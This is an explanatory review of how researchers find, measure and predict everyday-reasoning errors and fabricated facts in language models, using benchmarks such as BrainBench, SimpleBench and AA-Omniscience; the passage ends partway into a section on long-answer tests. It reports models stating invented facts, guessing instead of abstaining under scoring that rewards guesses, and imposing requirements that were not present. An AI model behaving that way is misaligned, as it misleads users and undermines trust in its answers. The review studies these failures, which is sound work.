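# Commonsense failures and fabricated facts in large language models: can they be predicted in advance?

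## What counts as a failure and what counts as a prediction

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers adjust billions of numerical parameters until the program is good at predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all run on such models. These models can solve hard problems in mathematics and programming, but they still get some everyday questions wrong and sometimes state invented facts. Anyone who wants to use one needs to find out, preferably beforehand, where it will make these errors.

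To answer a question, a language model splits the text into tokens (chunks of about a word or less) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Many recent models first generate a long series of intermediate steps in the same way. The model doesn't look up facts or check the finished answer against outside sources unless developers attach a search engine or some other tool.

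*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) divides training into two stages. In pretraining, the model learns the statistical distribution of language from a large body of text. In post-training, developers refine the result, often to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue mathematically that errors will arise in any program fitted to the distribution of language. They do not think the word-by-word procedure is to blame, since human speakers also produce one word at a time.

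Randomness matters for prediction because a model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) asked eight models 100 short everyday questions several times each. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, answered correctly in 80.3% of runs but got only 74% of the questions right every time. A prediction for a single question should therefore usually be a probability of success, since a flat yes or no will often be wrong by chance.

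### Two kinds of failure

Commonsense reasoning means drawing conclusions from unstated everyday knowledge about objects, events and people. The best-known recent failure is on the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away when you want to wash your car. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that the question began as a post on the social network Mastodon. The post's author tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking.

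These models probably had the information that washing a car requires the car. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks that were impossible for some everyday reason and surrounded by distracting numbers. In some cases, a model mentioned the problem but went along with the request anyway. When asked about the underlying fact without the misleading task, every model answered correctly in more than 90% of those cases. This is decent evidence that the models failed to use knowledge they had, though a high score was more likely because they had already mentioned the problem in the selected cases. The experiment shows less about answers that never mentioned it.

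A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model which simply favors driving in any walk-or-drive question would pass the car-wash test. To check for this, they change the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash, which makes walking the sensible choice. A model that still recommends driving probably got the original question right for a reason unrelated to the car. This makes failures harder to predict, because success on one instance (one question or task given to a model) may not carry over to a very similar one.

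A fabricated fact, which researchers usually call a hallucination, is a specific false statement that a model presents as true. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The correct behavior was abstention, which means declining to answer, for example by stating that it does not know.

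A wrong answer to the car-wash question is an error of inference, because the question and what every adult knows supply everything needed to answer it. A stranger's birthday can't be inferred. Unless the training text contained the date often enough for the model to reproduce it, the model has to look it up, abstain or guess. One would therefore expect the rarity of the fact to predict the birthday failure, and the demands and wording of the question to predict the car-wash failure.

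Some errors fit both categories, however. Kalai and colleagues also asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. They classify this as an "intrinsic" hallucination, a false output that contradicts the user's own prompt. But the question requires no outside fact, and the mistake looks at least as much like a reasoning error. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) defines a reasoning failure as a response that diverges significantly from expected logical coherence, contextual relevance or factual correctness, which is broad enough to include the birthday error as well.

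Surveys of hallucination classify errors in another way. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with knowledge about the world and include "factual fabrication" as a subtype, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the material the model is supposed to follow. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of the latter in which a news article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the model's summary says the regulator rejected it. The same survey notes that several overlapping schemes are in use and that the field has not settled on one. A workable rule is to ask whether the model could have avoided the error by having a missing fact or by reasoning better from the facts it had, though some errors could only have been avoided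 with both.

### Kinds of prediction

Most published numbers about models are averages. A benchmark is a fixed set of instances with a scoring rule, and its headline result is the share of instances that a model gets right. If a model answers 90% of a company's past customer questions correctly and next month's questions are similar, the company can expect about one wrong answer in ten, but it can't tell which answers will be wrong. Instance-level prediction estimates the probability of success for each question separately. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which sets out a research program on the subject, argues that the average is no longer sufficient for general-purpose systems. Averages are still useful, for example for choosing between two models or forecasting the performance of one that hasn't been built yet, but the company can't use them to decide whether to pass a particular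 customer's question to the model.

An instance-level prediction can come from a person, from the model itself (many systems can attach a confidence to their output), or from an assessor, a separate predictor that estimates the probability that a given model will succeed on a given instance. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a test by Nicholas Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's successes only marginally better than chance. GPT-4 is old now, and the finding may not hold for newer models, but it means we can't simply assume that a sensible user will foresee a model's failures.

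Predictions also differ in when they are made. An anticipative prediction comes before the model has answered and uses the question alone or the question plus facts about the model. A reactive prediction comes afterwards and can also examine the answer, which makes it easier. Anticipative prediction avoids running the model on hopeless questions, and a persuasive wrong answer cannot sway it. In an intermediate case, the predictor reads the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing the question) before any answer exists. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores models jointly with their assessors, permits this but forbids any use of the model's output.

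Whichever kind it is, the predictor has to work without the correct answer. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) notes that nobody has the correct answer in practical use, or there would be no reason to ask the model. Someone uses correct answers earlier, to mark the model's responses to a set of past questions, and then trains the assessor on the recorded successes and failures.

An assessor trained on exam questions may do well on further questions from the same exam because it has learned patterns specific to that exam, such as the model's tendency to fail on long case descriptions in one subject. Those patterns may disappear or reverse on out-of-distribution instances, which come from tasks or benchmarks unlike those in training. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that their baseline assessors scored lower on a second benchmark. Deployed models regularly receive unfamiliar questions, so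 an assessor's score on familiar ones should be treated as an optimistic estimate.

### Scoring a predictor

Suppose a model answers five questions and gets three right and two wrong. Three predictors each gave a probability of success beforehand. The numbers below are invented.

| Question | Model's answer | Graded predictor | Halved predictor | Flat predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | right | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
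| What to do when the internet is down | right | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Walk or drive to the car wash | wrong | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Number of Ds in a word | right | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| A little-known scholar's birthday | wrong | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| **Average prediction** | 0.60 right | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| **Brier score (lower is better)** | | 0.14 | 0.265 | 0.24 |

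AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) equals the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A perfect ranking scores 1, and chance scores 0.5. Three successes and two failures make six pairs. The graded predictor orders five of them correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. It wrongly rates the letter-counting question, which the model got right, below the car wash question, which the model got wrong. The flat predictor gives every question the same number, so all six pairs are ties. Each tie counts as half a correct pair, so it scores 0.5.

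A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so the model should correctly answer about 80% of the questions rated at 80%. Five questions are too few to check this at each probability level, but the averages show that the halved predictor is poorly calibrated. Its average prediction is 30%, while the model answers 60% of the questions correctly. Halving every number doesn't change the AUROC, because the order of the questions stays the same. The flat predictor's average matches the model's success rate exactly, but it gives every question the same probability and so can't distinguish likely successes from likely failures.

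With more data, evaluators sort the predictions into bins by stated probability and find the gap between the average prediction and the success rate in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of questions in its bin. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures calibration this way and uses AUROC for what it calls discrimination. The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reduces the two measures to whether the system is correct when it is confident and whether its confidence can separate success from failure.

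Whether ranking or calibration matters more depends on the use. A good ranking is enough for sending the riskiest tenth of questions to a human. Promising that errors among accepted questions will stay under 5% requires either calibrated probabilities or a fresh set of marked questions for choosing the cut-off. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), reflects both ranking and calibration. In the table, the halved predictor has a worse Brier score than the flat one, despite its better ranking. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that the Brier score also depends on the model's accuracy. A flat predictor that always gives the model's true success rate q scores q(1 − q), so even a useless predictor looks good when the model is very accurate. AUROC is safer for comparisons between models of different accuracy.

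In real systems too, calibration can improve without a matching improvement in discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents that carry out tasks with tools, and asked each to rate its confidence after finishing. Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, but not noticeably on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. The finding doesn't directly apply to prediction in advance, because the models rated themselves after each task and the τ-bench portion had only 26 tasks. Still, it is a good reason to distrust a single "confidence" number in a product announcement.

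### Why predictability is a separate good from accuracy

Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two driving systems. System A always detects pedestrians in daylight but has a predictably high failure rate at night. System B performs better overall, but its failures are random, so the driver never knows when to take over. They judge System A to be safer.

For example, suppose two systems each drive 100 trips, 30 of them at night. System A fails on 20 of the night trips and none of the day trips, so it succeeds 80% of the time. System B fails on 10 trips scattered at random, so it succeeds 90% of the time. If a human drives at night instead, A completes the remaining 70 trips without a failure, while B still fails on about seven. No other rule for choosing which 30 trips the human drives would help B more, because nothing distinguishes its bad trips in advance. But this arrangement requires a human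 to drive 30 trips. Where no human is available, or where refusing a trip is as bad as failing on it, B may be the better choice.

"Random" is also relative to whoever is looking. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six imaginary self-driving cars that all have the same average performance, 62.5%, spread differently over winding and foggy roads. For two of the cars, a simple formula with one variable (how winding the road is, or how foggy) predicts performance well. Two more need both variables. The last two seem to need something more complicated, if they have a pattern at all. The paper accordingly defines unpredictability with respect to a set of available predictors. In the simplest case, and in slightly simplified notation, it is

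$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat{p} \in \mathcal{F}_b} \; \mathbb{E}\left[S(\hat{p}(x), v)\right],$$

where x describes the instance, v is 1 for success and 0 for failure, S is a penalty such as the Brier score, and $\mathcal{F}_b$ contains every predictor that one can build within a budget b of data, computing power and so on. In words: the average penalty that remains after one has found the best affordable predictor. A new method can lower it without any change to the model.

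Even the best possible predictor incurs some expected Brier penalty when a model answers the same question inconsistently. If the model is correct in 70% of attempts, the best prediction is 0.7, and its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reducing that penalty further would require a more consistent model.

Predictability alone is no use either, because a model that always fails has zero unpredictability by this definition. PredictaBoard therefore ranks each pair of model and assessor by the share of questions it can accept while keeping errors under a chosen limit, so a model that always fails scores zero.

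## Finding where models fail at common sense

Predicting failures requires first finding some, which researchers mostly do by writing questions that look easy to people and counting how many a model gets wrong.

### The older tests

In 2012, Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed an influential test format called the Winograd schema. One example asks what "it" refers to in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The answer is the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", the answer becomes the suitcase. Because the grammar stays the same, the designers expected that a program would need to know something about containers to get both versions right.

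Larger multiple-choice tests followed in 2019 and 2020. WinoGrande has about 44,000 problems in the Winograd style. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. In Physical IQA, it picks the better of two ways to do something, such as cutting a piece of glass. Social IQA has questions about people's likely motives and reactions.

Models caught up within a few years. When HellaSwag came out, people got over 95% right and the best model got less than 50%. OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Tang notes that leading models are now near human level on most tests of this kind. Much of the rise presumably came from bigger models and more training text, but flaws in the tests also contributed. *Beyond Surface Simplicity* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that accidental patterns in the datasets inflated scores, and that models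 can solve some multiple-choice items without seeing the question.

A model with a good average score can also do badly on some of the questions. Lian and colleagues sorted the questions in CommonsenseQA, another test from this period, by how many pieces of knowledge a model drew on while reasoning to the answer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 84.1% on the easiest third and 59.3% on the hardest. The same model had produced the difficulty ratings, which is a little circular, but Gemma 2 9B had a gap of 19.6 points on the same questions.

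### BrainBench

Newer tests target models' weaknesses. To build BrainBench (March 2026), Tang collected known failures, sorted them into 20 categories by the shortcut that seemed to cause them, and wrote five questions per category. One question is whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 meters along the shore to get a boat repaired. Tang gave the models each question on its own, without examples or instructions to reason step by step, and used another language model to grade the answers.

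| Model | Accuracy, English | Right in every run, English | Accuracy, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 69% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.4, extended thinking | 74.0% | 64% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27% | 37.0% |
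| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7% | 24% | 32.3% |

Tang reports ten runs per question, but the totals are out of 300 answers per model, which would be three runs per question. The category scores also suggest three runs. Five questions run ten times each can only give multiples of 2%, but many of the scores are 67%, 73% or 87%, which are 10, 11 and 13 out of 15. So "right in every run" probably means three out of three, and requiring ten out of ten would have given lower numbers.

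The gap between accuracy and consistency averages 10.3 percentage points, and the two measures can rank models differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 is more accurate than GPT-5.4, but there are fewer questions that it gets right every time. A company that will ask each question only once, with nobody checking the answer, may prefer GPT-5.4 because its failures are more concentrated in particular questions, which should make them easier to anticipate.

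The models did worst on two categories, averaging 40% accuracy on each. In one, an object has to be present at the destination, as with the boat. In the other, the question involves observing something from a place where it isn't visible. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini scored 0% on the first, so the other six models must have averaged about 53%. The next lowest averages were on questions that depend on the scope of a word such as "exactly" (50%), questions that invite a stereotyped assumption, such as that a surgeon is male (51.7%), and questions where a literal reading misses a request or sarcasm (56.7%). The models did best on exponential growth, at 95%. Tang suggests that training data contains many classic puzzles about it.

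Categories are only a rough guide, though. In every run, all eight models failed the same three questions and solved the same ten others. One category contains questions of both kinds, so knowing only that a question belongs to it doesn't help much in predicting whether a model will fail.

Translating the questions into Chinese lowered the average score from 66.6% to 64.0%. Six models did worse, GPT-5.4 scored the same, and Claude Opus 4.6 improved by 6 points, so English wording alone does not explain the failures. Differences between individual models are harder to interpret because, with 100 questions, the margin of error for a model scoring near 80% is about 8 points either way. That margin puts the order of the top six models in doubt, but it is far too small to explain the gap between them and GPT-4o.

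Results within a category are much less reliable because each category has only 15 answers. Extended thinking, where the model generates intermediate steps before answering, raised overall accuracy by about 3 points for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. But GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on questions about everyday physics, and Tang concludes that extended thinking sometimes leads models to replace a correct first answer with a wrong one. That drop is only four answers, so it is weak evidence for Tang's explanation, which may still be right.

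### The car wash question, worked through

The only number in the car wash question is the distance, 50 meters. It is irrelevant, because the car has to get there however short the trip is. But for most errands, a short distance is a good reason to walk.

Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (February 2026) reports results from Opper, a company that sells access to models. The question was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. In a single run, 11 of the 53 models correctly chose driving. Over ten runs, five models were right every time, 15 some of the time and 33 never. The common reasons given for walking were that 50 meters is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose walking even though its answer mentioned that the car might have to go through the wash.

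Li and colleagues measured how strongly the distance influences the answer. They took seven models with public weights and computed a score from the probabilities of the two answers:

$$s = \log P(\text{walk}) - \log P(\text{drive})$$

A positive score favors walking. They placed the car wash at 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and did the same with a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If a model treated the car's presence as a strict requirement, the car wash score would stay below zero and barely change with distance. Instead, both scores fell with distance along curves of nearly the same shape:

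$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

Here d is the distance and δ is a roughly constant shift toward driving, between −2.0 and −10.1 depending on the model. So the need for the car is one consideration added to the others. In six of the seven models, it was too weak to outweigh the preference for walking short distances, and they switched to driving only at a distance between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

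The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, chose driving at every distance. Its curve had the same shape, but it had little preference for walking to begin with. Its score for coffee 10 meters away was only 0.9, and adding its average shift of −2.5 gives −1.6, or odds of about five to one in favor of driving. Yet in Wunderlich's test the same model was right in only one run out of ten. Li and colleagues read the probabilities of an immediate answer, while Opper also asked for written reasoning, so a model's result on this question may change with how it is asked.

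Li and colleagues also tried hiding or altering parts of the question. Removing the distance moved every model toward driving, whereas changes to the goal had smaller and less consistent effects, so the distance misleads the models. On a broader set of everyday scenarios, with 14 models, average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1% to 84.3% as the researchers weakened the misleading cue. Wu and colleagues similarly found that models were misled more often when the question contained more irrelevant numbers. A prominent detail that favors the wrong answer is therefore a warning sign one can look for before running the model.

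Counting correct "drive" answers also misses cases where the reasoning is wrong. Perplexity's Sonar passed Wunderlich's single run on the grounds that walking burns calories, producing food takes energy, and walking therefore pollutes more than driving. In the ten later runs, it gave the same argument but recommended walking every time.

To catch answers like this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios along the lines of their gift-card question. One edit, for example, replaces a couch with a lamp that one can easily carry. They score a model by its selectivity:

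$$S = p_A - p_R$$

where p_A is how often the model chooses the cautious action (such as driving) when the requirement applies, and p_R is how often it does so after the edit. A model that always drives gets p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so its selectivity is zero.

The test covered ten models, in versions available in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest p_A, 1.00, but it also chose the cautious action in 18% of cases where nothing required it, which put it fourth in selectivity at 0.816. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity, 0.876, and Llama 4 Scout the lowest, 0.410. Human raters scored 0.867, which is somewhat inflated because their agreement also decided which scenarios went into the test. Every model applied requirements that weren't there more often than it missed real ones.

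The exception is questions like the car wash one, where an object has to be at the destination. Models took this requirement into account 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other types of requirement. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to get new tires put on a car, models chose driving in 46% of runs on average.

Grading can also go wrong. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers. When its instructions described the hidden requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the edited scenarios as wrong, because it enforced a requirement that no longer applied. When given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded all 480 correctly.

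Whether a model fails a common-sense question can depend on the prompt. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose driving, the correct answer, in 20 runs of the bare question. Telling the model to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised this to 85%, while adding details about the user's car and where it was parked raised it to only 30%. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 with the four-step instruction alone, but only between 0% and 30% of the time over 20 runs when the instruction was placed inside longer prompts of the kind used in commercial products. These results cover one question and one family of models, but they are a good reason to test a model with the full prompt that its users will get.

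The improvement may also be smaller than it seems. Li and colleagues tried three reasoning prompts on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations clearly raised selectivity, by 0.041.

### Sorting the failures

BrainBench sorts questions by the trap they contain. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (February 2026), Song and colleagues sort the wider research literature along two axes. The first is the type of reasoning. Embodied reasoning depends on interaction with a physical environment. Non-embodied reasoning is either informal, meaning the intuitive judgments of everyday and social life, or formal, meaning the rule-based handling of symbols in logic, mathematics and code. The second axis is the type of failure:

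| Type of failure | What it means | Example in informal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | It comes from how developers build and train models, and affects many tasks | Earlier information in a prompt disrupts the recall of later updates |
| Application-specific limitation | It affects a domain where people expect competence | The model misjudges what another person believes |
| Robustness issue | Success turns into failure after a minor change | A reworded question about someone's beliefs gets a different answer |

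The second axis is more useful for prediction. A fundamental failure should also appear in untested tasks, while a limitation should mostly affect its own domain. If the problem is robustness, a model's success on one wording of a task is weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

Some failures are hard to classify. The car wash error looks like what Song and colleagues call weak inhibitory control, a failure to suppress a habitual response when the context requires something else, which they class as fundamental. But the answer also changes with the prompt, which makes it a robustness issue too. They allow for such overlap and describe cognitive biases, for example, as fundamental failures that show up as robustness problems. Calling a failure fundamental usually requires knowing its cause, and for many entries the survey can offer only hypotheses, such as attention that spreads too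 thinly over a complex task. Many of its examples also come from older models like GPT-4 and o1-mini, so its categories are more useful for deciding what to test than for identifying current faults.

### Scores through autumn 2026

SimpleBench is the longest-running record of how models do on questions of this sort. It has 213 multiple-choice questions, each with six options, about space, time, social situations and verbal traps. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, each model answers every question five times, and its score is its average accuracy.

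| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |

The first two scores come from SimpleBench itself, and the June score comes from a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. The September scores come from a copy of the leaderboard, dated 8 September, in Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), published by a browser company. In mid-November, the introduction on the SimpleBench site still listed Claude Fable as the top model, with 81.9%, so the introduction probably lags behind the leaderboard.

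The best models now score above the human baseline of 83.7%, but that baseline comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. Even if the nine were equally good, 225 answers would leave a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so a 3-point lead only shows that the best models are roughly level with this small group.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by a team led by Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, some with images. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the strictest score requires a model to succeed consistently across repeated runs and variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly in single attempts, but their strictest scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First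 Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies the model that scored 92.4% as GPT-6.2 Astra.

With repeated attempts, all five models could solve every family, so their remaining problem is consistency more than ability. Most of their errors have little to do with common sense, since visual perception accounts for 73% of all wrong answers and only 16 of the 544 questions test commonsense and physical reasoning. The July results from Li and colleagues are more informative about hidden requirements, though they predate the autumn models.

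### Are trick questions a fair test?

Few people ask a model whether to walk to a car wash, and the way researchers choose questions can lower scores a lot. Wu and colleagues built a set of 1,145 impossible tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, by testing each candidate question on a strong model. They kept a question if it sounded natural and the model fell for the trap. If the model spotted the trap, another model rewrote the question to hide it better. In July 2026, the best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided 54.8% of the traps, GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5%, and the weakest, MiniMax-M2.7, avoided 8.8%. Wu and colleagues say these scores don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

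Scores on commonsense tests depend partly on how researchers choose and grade the questions. Claude Opus 4.6 took the car's presence into account in all ten of Wunderlich's runs and scored 100%, after rounding, on Li and colleagues' scenarios where the hidden requirement applied. It scored 77.3% on BrainBench and 44.5% on Wu and colleagues' traps. Li and colleagues fixed their scenarios before trying any model, so they couldn't pick out the ones that models fail. Their test also has the model choose between two options, while Wu and colleagues require it to point out the impossibility unprompted and refuse to make a plan. That stricter standard explains part of the gap. GLM-5.1, for instance, recognized the trap but went along with the task in 44% of cases.

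These tests show that a type of failure exists, and the better ones show what triggers it, but their percentages are not the failure rates a company should expect on its own users' questions. To measure that rate, the company has to grade the model's answers to a random sample of those questions. If none of 300 answers shows the failure, the true rate is probably below 1%.

A small test is enough to prove that a model can fail, since that takes only one reproducible wrong answer. But ranking models that are a few points apart takes hundreds of questions, so the five in a BrainBench category can't support fine distinctions.

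The third objection, that people fail these questions too, is partly true. Opper had the survey company Rapidata put the car wash question to 10,000 people, and only 71.5% chose driving. Seven of the 53 models did better over ten runs. Test designers seem to generally overestimate how well people will do. *Simple Bench*, the 2024 paper on SimpleBench, said that English speakers could score above 90%, but its nine participants scored 83.7%. BrainBench has no human baseline, so Tang's claim that its questions are trivially easy for people is still an assumption.

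Some human errors also have causes other than carelessness. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found similar inconsistencies in people and language models. Both can predict that soup on a stove gets warmer, for example, but may still give a wrong answer about soup on a table. When participants saw the same questions twice, their accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60, so they tended to repeat their mistakes.

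This weakens the claim that such failures show a lack of something all humans have. It matters less to someone deciding whether to use a model, because a wrong answer does the same harm whether or not a person might have given it. Human and model errors are also distributed differently. If 28.5% of a company's advisers would tell a customer to walk to the car wash, most customers still get good advice, and the advisers can correct each other. If the company replaces them all with one of the 33 models that never got the question right, every customer who asks will get the wrong answer.

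## Measuring how often models fabricate facts

The commonsense tests mostly count right and wrong answers. Tests of factual knowledge need a third category because a model can also abstain, as DeepSeek-V3 should have done when Kalai and colleagues asked it for a birthday. With three categories, several reasonable formulas for the error rate can give very different numbers for the same answers. The choice of formula is one of the main reasons published "hallucination rates" range from about 1% to over 90%.

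### Three rates

Suppose two models each answer the same 1,000 questions. The numbers are invented.

| | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (R) | | 600 | 700 |
| Wrong (W) | | 40 | 270 |
| Declined (D) | | 360 | 30 |
| **Accuracy** | R / (R + W + D) | 60% | 70% |
| **Wrong out of all questions** | W / (R + W + D) | 4% | 27% |
| **Wrong out of attempted questions** | W / (R + W) | 6.3% | 27.8% |
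| **Wrong out of questions not answered correctly** | W / (W + D) | 10% | 90% |

Model B is more accurate, but all three of its error rates are higher than model A's, and the last is nine times as high. A company that will pass every question to the model needs the rate over all questions to estimate how many false answers to expect. A user who already has an answer needs the rate over attempted questions, which is the chance that the answer is false. The rate over questions not answered correctly measures how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't give the right one. This rate is 10% for model A, which declines to answer the rest of those questions, and 90% for model B.

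This last rate is easy to misread, because users also need the model's accuracy to work out how many false answers to expect. A model with 950 right answers, 45 wrong ones and 5 abstentions also scores 90%, but it is wrong on only 4.5% of all questions, about as often as model A. A model that declines everything scores 0%. The rate also covers different questions for each model, and model B's 300 leftover questions are probably more obscure on average than model A's 400. Multiplying the rate by the share of questions that the model didn't get right gives the rate over all questions, which for model B is 90% × 0.3 = 27%.

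Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer is worth 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k, model A earns 600 − 40k points and model B earns 700 − 270k. They tie at k = 100/230, or about 0.43, so model A is better if a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a right answer does good. Plain accuracy sets k to zero, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues consider this one reason why models guess.

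### Recall without tools: AA-Omniscience

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs a large test that counts abstentions separately from wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) described it in *AA-Omniscience* as having 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences and mathematics. A program built on a language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The main result is a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to k = 1. Model A would get 56 and model B 43. The company defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly right answers and abstentions.

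When the test came out in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. In October 2026, the company introduced version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model now answers 3,000 questions, once each, in its own words and without tools. The test therefore measures what a model can recall and whether it abstains when it can't. Models may perform quite differently with a search engine.

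At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon as the leader in net score and Claude Fable 5.1 as the leader in accuracy. The company publishes only some of the figures in that summary, but the rest can be calculated from them. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 must have been wrong on about 22% of all questions, since 68 − 46 = 22.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
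|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Accuracy | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong out of all questions | about 5% | about 22% |
| Wrong out of attempted questions | about 7% | about 24% |
| Wrong out of questions not answered correctly | 11% | about 69% |

These two models differ in the same way as models A and B. Claude Fable 5.1 knows more of the answers, but when it doesn't know, it usually answers anyway. It may suit someone who can check every answer, but Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice for someone who can't. Claude Opus 5.5 came second in net score with 48. With 3,000 questions, the margin of error on Claude Fable 5.1's score is about plus or minus 3 points, so the gap between the two Claude models is weak evidence that one is better than the other.

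Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score was not among the top three, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly, and it was probably wrong on between 2% and 4% of all questions. At that level, mistakes in the answer key start to matter. An estimated 3% or so of the questions in SimpleQA, an older test of short factual questions, are faulty. If AA-Omniscience had a similar share, some of Gemini 4 Argon's apparent errors could be correct answers.

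A model can get a low rate while knowing almost nothing. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on the earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. It abstained or gave a partly right answer on 99 of every 100 questions that it didn't get right.

People who repeat these figures often leave out the denominator. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, writes that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of questions. In April, Artificial Analysis listed a rate of 22% for a version of Grok 4.20, but as a share of the questions the model had not answered correctly. If the model got half of the questions right, it gave wrong answers to only 11% of all questions. The 4.2% in the headline is also doubtful. The company's page gave 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, so Voss may have confused the two models, unless the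 company changed the figure in the following week.

Two checks suggest that the scores measure recall fairly well. The company has published some of the questions and kept the others private. Models that had memorized the published questions would do better on them, but across 86 models the average difference between the two sets of scores was 0.2 points, and the sets correlated at 0.991. The choice of grader also seems to matter little. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the language models that check answers in its tests, and most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point, though one gained 2.7.

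### Long answers, with and without web search

People often ask models for explanations and then ask follow-up questions. The explanations can be long and contain many separate claims, so a grader can't simply mark them right or wrong. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models on conversations that start from 950 questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model has to cite a source for every factual claim.

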